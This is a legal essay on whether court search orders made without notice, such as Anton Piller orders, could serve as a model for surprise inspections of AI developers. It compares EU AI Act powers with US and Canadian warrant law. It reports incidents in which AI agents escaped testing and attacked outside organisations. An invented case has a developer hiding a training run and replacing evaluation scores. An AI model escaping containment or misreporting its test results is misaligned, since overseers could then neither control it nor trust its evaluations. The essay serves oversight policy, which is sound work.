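# Court search orders without notice as a model for surprise inspections of AI developers

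## What a search order without notice is, and what an AI developer holds

A search order is a civil court order that commands a party to let named people enter its premises, search for specified evidence and preserve it. The judge makes the order before that party knows anyone has asked for it. Many lawyers still call it an Anton Piller order, after *Anton Piller KG v Manufacturing Processes Ltd & Ors* (1975), in which the Court of Appeal became the first senior English court to approve the practice. Courts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have since adopted it. The order is meant to stop a defendant who learns of a claim from destroying the documents that would prove it. An AI developer that had broken the law could also destroy evidence if it had warning, and could do so more easily because its records are computer files. Whether the rules for search orders could also govern surprise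 inspections of such a developer depends first on what those rules are and what kinds of cases judges developed them for.

Civil courts ordinarily hear both sides before making an order. At a later stage, called discovery, each side must also show the other its relevant documents, including damaging ones, but this works only if the documents still exist. A judge can instead make an order ex parte, meaning after hearing only the applicant and without notice to the party affected. This preserves surprise, but the judge loses the best check on error, which is an opponent with a reason to look for flaws in the applicant's account.

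In exchange, the courts require two things of the applicant, as a solicitor with experience of these searches explained in the Law Gazette, the journal of English solicitors. The applicant must give full and frank disclosure, which means telling the judge everything material, including whatever helps the absent party. It must also give an undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the searched party if the order proves unjustified or the applicant's side carries it out wrongly. Judges have still been uneasy about these orders. In *Lock International Plc v Beswick*, as vLex reports it, the court said that an intrusive order made without notice is contrary to the normal principles of justice even where the defendant is guilty, and accepted it only where the applicant would otherwise suffer a denial of justice.

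### The Anton Piller case

Anton Piller KG, a German maker of electric motors and generators, had designed a frequency converter for IBM's computers. Its British agent, Manufacturing Processes Ltd, held Piller's drawings and a confidential manual. In October 1975 the agent's commercial manager and sales manager, upset by their company's conduct, went to Piller of their own accord. They said the agent was secretly passing Piller's designs to other German companies so that one of them could build a copy. Lord Denning, who presided in the Court of Appeal, called the two men "defectors" and acknowledged that a court might not have trusted their word alone. But documents from the rival companies supported their account, including a telex with a guarantee that the rival's prototype would have exactly the same features as Piller's machine.

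Piller was about to launch a new converter and wanted an injunction to stop the copying. It also feared that the agent would destroy the papers or send them abroad if given notice. On 26 November its lawyers went before Mr Justice Brightman without telling the other side. The judge found "strong prima facie evidence" of copying and granted the injunction, but refused to order the search. He accepted that defendants might suppress evidence, but said civil justice had to live with that risk except in extreme cases. Otherwise, he said, such an order could become "an instrument of oppression" when a wealthy plaintiff accused someone of modest means and the court had heard only the plaintiff's evidence.

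Hugh Laddie, then 29, was Piller's barrister on the appeal. Berryman (2007), in *Thirty Years After*, credits him with working out the order from historical research into the practice of the old Chancery courts. The fuller law report of the Court of Appeal's decision (1975) sets out his argument. Laddie said that judges restrict defendants' business and property by injunction every day, but that an injunction is no use where the defendant may get rid of the material. He knew of seven earlier applications for such orders, of which judges had granted five. In the only one reported, *EMI v Pandit* (1974), Mr Justice Templeman had asked for a very strong case and at least a high probability of irreparable harm. Laddie thought that too strict, because an applicant can hardly ever prove that a defendant is a rogue at a hearing the defendant does not attend.

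The Court of Appeal heard Piller in private on 2 December, made the order that day and gave its reasons in public on the 8th. The order closely followed the draft that Brightman had turned down. Under that draft, the defendants had to admit up to two people authorised by Piller and up to two from its solicitors, between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. The visitors could inspect documents about the design, manufacture and sale of copies of Piller's equipment, and take them into the solicitors' custody. Because Piller was a foreign company, it had to back its undertaking in damages with a £10,000 bond.

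The transcript ends with Denning asking what had happened. Laddie replied that the defendants had let the searchers in, but one director was out of the country with one of the most important files. Piller saw the file after a delay and still doubted that it had come back intact. Part of the evidence was therefore somewhere else during the search that gave these orders their name, and this is also the main difficulty in searching any modern computing business.

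### Permission, and the price of refusing it

Since *Entick v Carrington* in 1765, no English court has had power to issue a general warrant to enter a house and look for incriminating papers. A householder can shut the door on anyone who tries, and Denning said that none of the judges wished to weaken this principle. He avoided conflict with it by having the judge order the defendant to permit entry, rather than authorise the solicitors to enter against the defendant's will. The solicitors may not break down a door, slip in at the back or climb through an open window. If the defendant refuses, they must accept the refusal and report it to the court.

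Denning cited an 1821 House of Lords case about an order that the East India Company permit the inspection of a warehouse. Lord Redesdale had explained that such an order operates on the person and gives nobody authority to use force. Denning admitted that the precedent was weak, since it concerned the value of a building rather than a search for documents, and the company had known about the application. To justify an order without notice, he relied on the court's inherent power to see justice done.

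A judge can punish disobedience of the order as contempt of court, with a fine or imprisonment. Refusing entry also hurts the defendant at trial. Lord Justice Ormrod, who sat with Denning, thought this the greater danger, because the refusal might turn out to be the most damning evidence in the case. If the judge should never have made the order, the court can take that into account in dealing with the contempt, but the defendant has to decide whether to allow the search before knowing how the court will rule.

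A police search warrant differs from a search order in almost every respect. Public officers carry out the warrant, usually to find evidence of a crime, and can force their way in. A search order is granted to a private litigant, whose own lawyers have traditionally carried out the search, and the occupier is physically able to keep them out. Both can be used on the same premises at the same time. In a British case before the European Commission of Human Rights, police with a warrant and solicitors with an Anton Piller order had entered together in 1981, and the occupier complained about how the solicitors had served and executed their order.

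The difference may mean little to the person searched. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Celanese Canada Inc. v. Murray Demolition Corp* (2006), a dispute over alleged industrial espionage, Mr Justice Binnie wrote that the order bears "an uncomfortable resemblance to a private search warrant", and that to an ordinary citizen on the doorstep the absence of forcible entry may look like "a distinction without a meaningful difference". The British government's own language supports this. Hansard (1991) records that the Attorney-General, asked in Parliament who could enter a home without the resident's permission, replied that a solicitor could do so only when executing an Anton Piller order. Under Denning's theory, a solicitor executing the order still needs permission to enter.

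The distinction matters more for a large company, which has lawyers on call and can compare the likely penalty for contempt with what the search would turn up. A frightened family will nearly always open the door, but a firm that stands to lose its right to operate might reasonably consider refusing.

### Three conditions in England, four in Canada

Ormrod said the order lay at the extremity of the court's powers and set out three conditions for making it, which English courts still apply. Thirty years later the Supreme Court of Canada stated four conditions, drawing on *Anton Piller* and a run of Canadian decisions.

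| | England (Ormrod, 1975) | Canada (Supreme Court, 2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the case | An extremely strong prima facie case | A strong prima facie case |
| Harm | Very serious damage to the applicant, potential or actual | Very serious damage to the applicant from the alleged misconduct, potential or actual |
| Possession | Clear evidence that the defendants have incriminating documents or things | Convincing evidence that the defendant has incriminating documents or things |
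| Destruction | Part of the same condition: a real possibility that they may destroy the material before a hearing with both sides | A separate condition: a real possibility that the defendant may destroy the material before discovery can begin |

A strong prima facie case is one whose evidence would probably win if it went unanswered. England required an "extremely strong" prima facie case and Canada a "strong" one. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a judge who has heard only one side cannot reliably tell the two apart. Still, the English wording is stricter. Brightman had found strong prima facie evidence against Piller's agents and refused to order the search, although the extremity of the remedy worried him more than any weakness in the proof.

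The Canadian court divided Ormrod's third condition into two, so an applicant has to prove separately that the defendant has the evidence and that the defendant may destroy it. In 1975 the division would have made little difference, since an agent secretly copying its principal's machine plainly had the drawings and a motive to get rid of them. But a company may clearly hold the evidence and have no record of dishonesty, or be dishonest and keep the evidence with somebody else. The Canadian wording also covers the risk of destruction over a longer period, up to discovery, which begins well after the first hearing at which a defendant can appear.

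Denning's statement of the test included a condition that neither list kept: the inspection should "do no real harm to the defendant or his case". For a cabinet of drawings, a judge could meet that condition by having the solicitors hold the papers. The same protection is harder to promise to a company whose main asset is a set of files that an inspector could copy.

### How the exceptional order became routine

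The Attorney-General told Parliament in 1991 that the government kept no statistics on these orders, so the number the English courts made can only be estimated. Reported figures put it at about 500 a year between 1975 and 1980, with a tenfold fall by the 1990s. The figure of 500 cannot be right for 1975 itself if Laddie's count of seven applications by that December was even roughly complete. Other evidence confirms that the orders multiplied. The senior partner of one London firm estimated that it alone had executed some 300 in about a decade, according to the Law Gazette (1995). According to NIPC Law (2020), an intellectual property lawyer's blog, the orders went from exceptional to commonplace, and serious abuses followed.

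Part of the explanation is that the order served two purposes. Berryman separates cases in which the applicant needed evidence for a later trial from those in which it wanted pirated goods off the market. In piracy cases, a search meant to preserve evidence often ended the dispute. The applicant took the tapes away, few defendants had the money or the legal defence to continue, and the court gave judgment by default.

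In *Columbia Picture Industries v Robinson*, decided in the mid-1980s, film companies had obtained a search order against a man whose business consisted almost entirely of pirated videos. Mr Justice Scott had no doubt about the piracy and gave the companies an injunction to protect their films. But he also found that they had obtained the search order for an improper purpose and without full disclosure to the court that granted it. He objected more generally that courts were regularly depriving people of property and closing down their businesses on applications those people knew nothing about, through orders they had to obey even if a judge had been wrong to make them.

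Laddie came to agree. Strowel and Hanley (2010), in *The Anton Piller Case and Its Legacy*, quote a 1990 article in which Laddie and the academic Martin Dockray compared the orders with torture because both appeal to people who like to get their evidence with the least effort. Laddie and Dockray conceded that the orders, unlike torture, were sometimes justified. They also described ransacked files, disrupted trade, demoralised staff, and the shock and anger of people who open the door to strangers who have a court order and demand immediate entry.

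*Universal Thermosensors Ltd v Hibben and Others* (1992) led to reform. A company had sued former employees over confidential information, and its solicitors executed the search order at one defendant's house at 7.15 in the morning. She was alone with her small children and had no practical chance of getting a lawyer at that hour. In his judgment, Sir Donald Nicholls, the senior Chancery judge, set out safeguards for later searches. The most important was that an independent solicitor should serve the order and oversee the search. A standard form of order followed in 1994, and the Civil Procedure Act 1997 gave search orders a basis in statute.

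It is debatable whether the safeguards put an end to search orders generally or only to the bad ones. The Law Gazette contributor, writing soon after the standard form appeared, thought it had revived a dying institution. Strowel and Hanley suspect that expense drove English lawyers away, and cite a 1998 software industry estimate of £30,000 to £50,000 for a search at one commercial company. Both could be true, since a price that deters a small trader's rival need not deter a multinational. It would not deter a well-funded regulator investigating an AI company either, so cost would do little to keep such searches rare.

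### What an AI developer holds

The evidence in the 1975 case was drawings, a manual and some telexes. The evidence an AI developer holds is nearly all digital, and different kinds of it prove different things.

A working AI model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. A large model has many billions of weights, stored in ordinary files. Nobody can read these files as they would a document, so an examiner who wants to know what a model can do has to run it and test it. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which training can resume after a fault. A series of checkpoints is something like a set of dated drafts. Developers delete many of them to save storage, so a missing checkpoint proves little by itself.

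Training logs show what the developer trained, on which data and machines, when, and with what results. They are the closest equivalent to account books, since an inspector can estimate the total computation by multiplying the number of processors by the hours they ran and their speed. Evaluation records cover the tests that staff ran on the model, including the questions, the model's answers, the scores and the staff's reports. An inspector would want the answers as well as the report, because anyone with access can change a reported score in a few seconds, but changing thousands of stored answers to match it takes far more work.

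The developer's code includes the programs that train and test the model, and most software companies keep their code in a system that stores each earlier version with the name of whoever made the change. A log can record that somebody stopped a training run, but the reason is likely to appear only in staff messages. A popular service may also hold millions of user conversations, including some about illness, money, marriages and legal trouble. These conversations seldom have much to do with how the company trained its model, and in the ordinary sense they belong to people who aren't suspected of anything.

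Search orders have already adapted to some of this. Binnie thought them especially useful at a time when people can so easily delete, move or destroy documents on computers. Solicitors executed one such order in England and Wales in 2018. It required the defendant to hand over passwords and open up online storage and web-based email, as the Court of Appeal's judgment in *TBD v Simons* (2020) sets out. The dispute was over material taken from a former employer, and the experts copied a handful of computers, a phone, a hard drive, a server and some online accounts. An AI developer's computer systems are several orders of magnitude larger.

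### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains large AI models. Its staff work in one office, and it trains and runs its models on computers and storage rented from three cloud providers. The law where it operates requires developers to report to a regulator any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.

An engineer who left Larkfield three months ago says that the company trained such a model last winter and never reported it. According to the engineer, Larkfield ran the first part of the training with one provider and the second with another, and logged them as separate projects, each below the threshold. The engineer also says that the finished model did alarmingly well in tests of whether it could help someone break into computer networks, and that staff then replaced its scores in the evaluation records with the milder scores of an earlier checkpoint.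 The engineer has kept two messages from a manager that seem to refer to the change, but has no logs, weights or copy of the original results. Larkfield does not know that the engineer has spoken to anybody.

This position closely resembles Piller's: there is an insider's account, a few documents to support it, and a company that could hide or destroy the rest of the evidence. Piller had two insiders and documents from the other side of the bargain, which is more than the engineer can offer. But records could settle the allegation against Larkfield. Logs from the two providers would show whether the projects were a single run. Any surviving checkpoints would let an expert repeat the tests and see which scores belong to which version of the model.

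### Two ways of borrowing the model

A court could make a search order against Larkfield in a lawsuit under existing law. Suppose a bank bought access to the model relying on the altered evaluation records and now wants to sue. In England, it could apply under section 7 of the 1997 Act. The practitioners' guide *Granting a search order* explains that this section lets a court direct any person to permit a search of premises in England and Wales and the copying of whatever the order describes. The bank would have to satisfy the same conditions as Piller, promise to pay damages if it turned out to be wrong, and pay for the search. The order would protect the bank's claim, and would serve the public's interest in the unreported training only where that interest overlapped with the claim.

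The other way is for a legislature to copy the conditions and safeguards into a regulator's power to inspect. There is some precedent for legislating the model. Strowel and Hanley trace Article 7 of the European Union's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property partly to the Anton Piller order and partly to its French counterpart, the *saisie-contrefaçon*. But under Article 7, as under the 1997 Act, a private party with a claim still applies to a judge. If the regulator were the applicant, Larkfield would face a public authority instead of a commercial opponent. That would remove part of what troubled Binnie, who stressed that a search order is not given to a public authority to execute. But the regulator would have no damage of its own to prove, may already have powers to demand documents, and might use what it found to impose a penalty. The drafters would have to decide what should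 replace Ormrod's condition about harm to the applicant, whether the state should promise compensation for a mistaken search, and whether Larkfield could still refuse entry and accept the consequences.

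## What regulators may demand from AI developers, with and without warning

A regulator with its own legal powers might get Larkfield's records without searching for them. Public authorities examine companies in several ways, which differ in how much warning the company gets and how long the authority stays.

With a request, the authority names the documents or access it wants and sets a deadline. The company collects the material, so a request takes the authority little work and disturbs few people, but a dishonest company has until the deadline to decide what to hand over. In an unannounced inspection, officials go to the company and look for themselves, usually for a few days. With embedded evaluators, the authority keeps people inside the company permanently, with passes and accounts like those of the staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since the late 1970s with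 resident inspectors, who have offices at the power plants.

An embedded evaluator might have noticed Larkfield's second training project when it started. An inspector would have to find traces of it months later, and a request for information would uncover it only if somebody at Larkfield answered honestly. But evaluators who work alongside the staff for years may come to see things as the staff do, and the company has to trust them with nearly all its secrets.

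### Requests under the EU's AI Act

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) ranked the European Union's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other products. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

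Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can start by asking a provider for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted and set a deadline for the reply.

If the answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which has a representative from every member state, so quite a few people may know of the plan before the provider does. The Commission can then request access through an API, a connection that lets outside programs use the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. It must again give reasons and a deadline. Under Article 93 it can ask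 the provider to obey the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting access or any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which is useful for understanding a complicated system but removes any surprise.

A provider that intentionally or negligently denies access for an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commentators disagree about this maximum. Christoph puts it at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but *Article 101* contains no such lower maximum.

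The maximum fine for withholding records is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on models. A provider that expects its records to prove a serious breach may therefore risk no larger a fine by withholding them than by handing them over. Withholding them would still give the Commission a reason to investigate further, and perhaps to restrict the model.

### Access like an employee's

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out the details. An evaluation can involve access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while using it. They may have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, or more. The Commission can also specify a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider could not comply by offering a connection so slow that the tests took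 months.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the evaluators' questions would learn what the Commission suspected, and might adjust the model to pass. But those logs would also be the provider's best evidence if an evaluator damaged a file or copied more than the request allowed. The regulation requires outside experts to be independent of the provider, but it does not appoint anyone to watch them work the way a supervising solicitor does in an English search.

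The Commission's decision must set a time limit for access, which the provider can ask to extend. Under the regulation's general rule, a period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. A demand sent on a Friday afternoon for access within one day would therefore normally give the provider the whole weekend.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. That is a heavier consequence than a search order, yet it seems to require less proof, since Ormrod required an extremely strong prima facie case for a search. The two orders have different purposes,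 though. Keeping a dangerous model off the market protects the public while the Commission investigates, but does little to stop the provider from deleting its records.

The Commission's procedure is much better suited to finding out what a model can do now than what its developer did in the past. Suppose Larkfield operated in the EU and the Commission used these powers. If the request gave reasons, the managers might well infer that somebody had talked about the evaluation records. Experts with staff-level access could test whether the finished model is as good at breaking into networks as the engineer says. They would find it harder to prove that staff had replaced the old scores, because Larkfield could have deleted the earlier checkpoint and cleaned up the files before they logged in.

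### Whether the Commission can arrive unannounced

Nothing in Articles 91 to 93, Article 101 or the implementing regulation lets officials enter a model provider's premises, with or without warning. The closest power is access to the hosting infrastructure, which the provider grants by a deadline it already knows. The Commission could hardly have added a power of entry in the implementing regulation, because Article 92 authorises it only to set the detailed arrangements for evaluations.

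Another part of the Act allows surprise inspections. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, adding Article 75a, which lets the AI Office carry out on-site inspections. This power comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, under which national authorities check that products on sale meet EU rules, and which expressly provides for "unannounced on-site inspections". Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspectors' powers in a draft of the amendment with those in competition law.

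But Article 75a covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, rather than the models inside them. Under *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model or one from its corporate group, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore comes under both sets of powers.

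| | The company's model | A chatbot built on that model |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Articles 91 to 93 and Regulation 2026/1755 | Article 75a |
| Warning | A written request with a deadline | None needed for an inspection |
| Entry | No power to enter | The company's business premises, land and property in the EU |
| What officials can do | Test the model with the access the provider gives them | Examine and copy data, question staff, seal rooms and records |
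| If the company resists | A fine under Article 101 | A fine, daily penalties and, where necessary, help from the police |

The daily penalty can reach 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. The AI Office can inspect on broad grounds, even before it opens a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds for suspicion. An applicant could not obtain a search order from a court with so little justification.

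A company might still argue that it was entitled to a warning. The product regulation gives businesses at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, decision or order, and the Omnibus extends that right to companies under the AI Office's supervision. The exception for cases where urgency makes a hearing impossible does not mention the risk that the company will destroy evidence. The AI Office could reply that a power to inspect unannounced would be pointless if the company had to get two weeks' notice. That seems the better reading, though an explicit exception for unannounced inspections would have settled the question.

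It is harder to say whether the AI Office could use a visit about Larkfield's chatbot to look for the hidden training run. Officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which on a generous reading include the rules on models. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), a competition case, the Commission told its inspectors before a raid about a suspicion outside the raid's stated subject. They found documents on it, and the Commission relied on those documents to order further inspections. The Court of Justice annulled those later inspection decisions. The AI Office would probably face the same objection if it sent specialists in model training to ask about a chatbot.

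The visit also might not reach the evidence. The power of entry covers the company's own premises in the Union. Larkfield's logs are on computers that belong to three other companies, and those computers could be anywhere.

### The first inquiries, into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has given warning in all of its first inquiries under the Act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

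Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she has not named the companies. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

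The companies may first argue that the Act does not apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the two exemptions at issue. One covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

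The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition favours the companies because nobody intended these agents to escape, even though breaking into a real company's computers has real-world effects. The Commission may have a better argument about timing, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. The exemption would not help a company much if it was testing a model it already sold, or if its duty to manage the risks of released models extends to how it tests related models.

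Surprise would have added little here because the companies had announced the incidents themselves, whereas Larkfield has announced nothing. Larkfield could also make the same argument about the exemption if it had never released the model, and a regulator would need to answer that argument before sending inspectors. A private applicant for a search order likewise has to show that it has a legal claim before a judge will consider whether the evidence is at risk.

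### Who approves a dawn raid

Competition authorities have far more experience with surprise inspections. In a dawn raid, the Commission inspects business premises without notice, looking for evidence of price-fixing and similar offences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) warned AI companies that competition inquiries can involve hundreds of thousands of documents, and that the Commission particularly values drafts because it believes they can reveal a company's true intentions. The law firm expected some of these habits to carry over to AI.

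The Commission orders these raids by its own decision, without prior approval from an EU judge. A national judge may have to authorise the use of force, and must authorise the search of a private home. Article 75a follows the same pattern. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask the AI Office to explain its suspicions. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can rule on whether the decision was lawful, normally after the inspection is over.

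In *Imagens Médicas Integradas*, three joined cases about emails seized by Portugal's competition authority, the Court of Justice considered what an authority may do without a judge's approval. In an earlier case, *Landeck*, it had required police to get approval from a court or independent body before searching a phone. According to the law firm VBB (2025), the Court took the exceptional step of reopening the hearing to consider whether the same rule should protect personal data in work emails.

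The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 16 July 2026 that EU law does not prevent a competition authority from seizing business emails between employees and managers without a court's prior authorisation, according to its press release *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026). National law must, however, strictly limit the authority's powers and provide adequate safeguards against abuse, in particular effective review by a court afterwards.

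The judges were less comfortable about personal devices. Hirst (2026), in *EU judges back antitrust enforcers' seizure of emails*, expected this to make the outcome somewhat less welcome to the authorities. The law firm Schoenherr asks whether Czech officials can keep searching, without a judge's approval, phones that employees use for both work and private life. At Larkfield, a manager who wanted old test scores replaced might well have sent the instruction from such a phone.

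A judge who has to approve a search beforehand can stop a bad one. If the review comes afterwards, the court can annul the decision and exclude the evidence, but officials will still know what they read. However, a court reviewing the search later hears both sides and knows what the inspectors actually did. A search order offers some of the benefits of both, because a judge approves it first and the defendant can later ask the court to set it aside. That arrangement would protect Larkfield more than Article 75a, under which a judge may be able to examine very little beforehand and, in some countries, may not be involved at that stage at all.

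### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has applied it to businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector wanted to inspect the working area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Court upheld the refusal.

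It also made the warrant fairly easy to get. The agency could either point to specific evidence of a violation or show that it had chosen the firm under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria. This is a lower standard than police must meet for a criminal search. A judge could issue the warrant ex parte, so an inspector who had been turned away could come back without further notice. For a plumbing firm, this keeps most of the benefit of surprise, because dangerous wiring takes time to fix. An AI developer could delete a lot between the two visits, so its regulator would want the warrant before the first visit.

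The Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from the government. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard in which police found stolen vehicles. Warrantless inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and needs them to make the regulation work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

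*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow the exception for closely regulated industries is. Los Angeles required hotel operators to show police their guest registers on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because operators had no chance to get a ruling from a neutral decision-maker before they had to comply. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard) and declined to add hotels.

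The Court remarked that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public, and an AI regulator could argue that the most capable AI models do. But that risk would probably not be enough to justify inspections without a warrant unless there were also an established body of detailed regulation, which American AI developers do not have. For now, a US agency would probably need a warrant to inspect Larkfield without notice.

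The judges in *Patel* also said that if a hotel might tamper with its register before a hearing, police could guard the register in the meantime or seek a warrant ex parte. An officer can guard a book on a reception desk, but it is much less clear how anyone would guard logs that a dozen engineers can access from home.

### Seizing trade secrets without notice

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives American law a closer equivalent to the search order. A company whose trade secret has been stolen can ask a federal judge, without notice to the other side, to order the seizure of property when this is necessary to stop the secret from spreading. Congress limited the remedy to extraordinary circumstances.

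Several of the conditions resemble Ormrod's. The applicant must show that it is likely to prove the theft, that it faces immediate and irreparable injury, that the other side has the secret and the property to be seized, and that with notice that person would destroy, move or hide the material. It must also show that an ordinary court order would not work because the other side would evade it. The judge weighs the harm to the applicant against the legitimate interests of the person accused. The harm to the applicant must also substantially outweigh any harm to third parties, which would matter a great deal if someone tried to seize a server that other customers were using.

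The seizure works quite differently from an Anton Piller search. Federal or other law enforcement officers carry it out, and the applicant may not take part. Congress allowed forced entry, which Denning had ruled out, but the judge's order must state whether the officers may use force to open locked areas. The court takes custody of the material and must hold a hearing within seven days unless the parties agree otherwise. The applicant must provide security for damages in case the seizure was wrongful.

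The Act would not help a regulator with Larkfield, because Larkfield is accused of hiding its own secrets rather than stealing someone else's. But it shows that a legislature can have public officers carry out searches under the strict conditions of a private search order. Anyone drafting an inspection power for AI could borrow that combination.

### Proposals for evaluators who stay

*The strongest AI bills yet*, which the publication Transformer ran in December 2026, describes three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate advanced AI, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

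Evaluators who already work in a developer's offices don't need to arrive unannounced. Their presence would also make it harder for staff to alter test results unnoticed, because the evaluators would have access to the same files. This depends on the evaluators seeing all of the company's work, including projects that managers have hidden under unremarkable names and run with a different cloud provider.

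Permanent access would raise the Fourth Amendment question again, since a government official stationed in a developer's office would be there to inspect it. Nuclear operators accept resident inspectors as part of a licensing system, and they cannot operate without a license. A law that required government approval before an AI system's release could give a regulator similar leverage, and would help it argue that the industry had become closely regulated.

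### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada requires more judicial scrutiny before a search than the EU does. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), its Supreme Court struck down a power that officials had used to search a newspaper's offices in a competition inquiry, partly because the person who approved the search belonged to the body that investigated such cases. Under the ruling, someone able to act judicially must approve a search beforehand, where feasible, on sworn evidence. Canada's competition authority now applies to a judge for its warrants and can do so ex parte (without the other side present). A bill that would have let a minister order audits of AI systems died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

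In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The competition authority, by contrast, can enter business premises without a warrant. It must ordinarily give two working days' notice, but not if it reasonably suspects that the occupier took part in the offence. It needs a warrant from a judge to enter by force. One ground for a warrant is a reasonable suspicion that the premises hold documents which the occupier would hide, remove, tamper with or destroy if the authority asked for them. This ground, set out in a statute that public officials use, is nearly the same as Ormrod's third condition.

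## The first two conditions: a strong case and serious harm

An applicant for a search order must show a strong prima facie case that Larkfield broke the law, and that the breach has caused or could cause very serious damage. Both conditions apply even if there is clear evidence that Larkfield would destroy its records. Judges developed them for disputes in which one party accuses another of injuring it. A regulator that enforces safety rules may have suffered no injury, and may want to inspect a company it has no particular reason to suspect.

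### What makes a case strong

For most temporary injunctions, a Canadian applicant only has to raise a serious issue to be tried, which usually means that the claim is not frivolous. A search order requires a strong prima facie case, which is a much higher standard. In *R. v. Canadian Broadcasting Corp.* (2018), a case about another kind of injunction, Canada's Supreme Court described that standard as a strong likelihood, on the law and the evidence presented, that the applicant will succeed at trial.

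The applicant needs evidence for every element of its claim. For the unreported training, a regulator would have to show that Larkfield trained a single model, that the training used more computation than the threshold, that Larkfield did not report it, and that no exemption applied. The engineer's story about the altered scores would not prove any of this, although it might make a judge more willing to believe that the managers were hiding something.

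The evidence comes in affidavits, written statements that witnesses swear are true, and nobody cross-examines the witnesses before the search. Binnie wrote for the Supreme Court of Canada that the judge must trust the witnesses to be candid and complete, and must rely at least as much on the lawyers' professional responsibility.

### Telling the judge the other side's case

The duty of full and frank disclosure is meant to fill this gap. Bell (2017), a judge of Canada's Federal Court, explained in *Bell Canada v. Lackman* that the duty covers the law as well as the facts. The applicant must point out any statute or earlier decision that might count against it. It must also make proper enquiries before applying, which Adobe failed to do in a case that Binnie called troubling.

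A regulator applying for an order against Larkfield would have to tell the judge why the engineer left, and about any quarrel over pay or promotion. It would also have to say that the two messages might have an innocent meaning, that the law may exempt research models, and that it could have sent Larkfield a request for information instead. If its own specialists thought the two training projects might really have been separate, it would have to tell the judge that too.

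In *Brink's Mat Ltd v Elcombe* (1987), the English Court of Appeal held that if an applicant failed to disclose relevant facts, a court may cancel the order to deprive the applicant of any advantage from it, even if the judge would have made the same order on full information. The court may also keep the order in force if the omission was innocent and not very important. The applicant may also have to pay damages. In the *Columbia Picture* case about pirated videos, Mr Justice Scott awarded £10,000 over the way the film companies had obtained and carried out their search.

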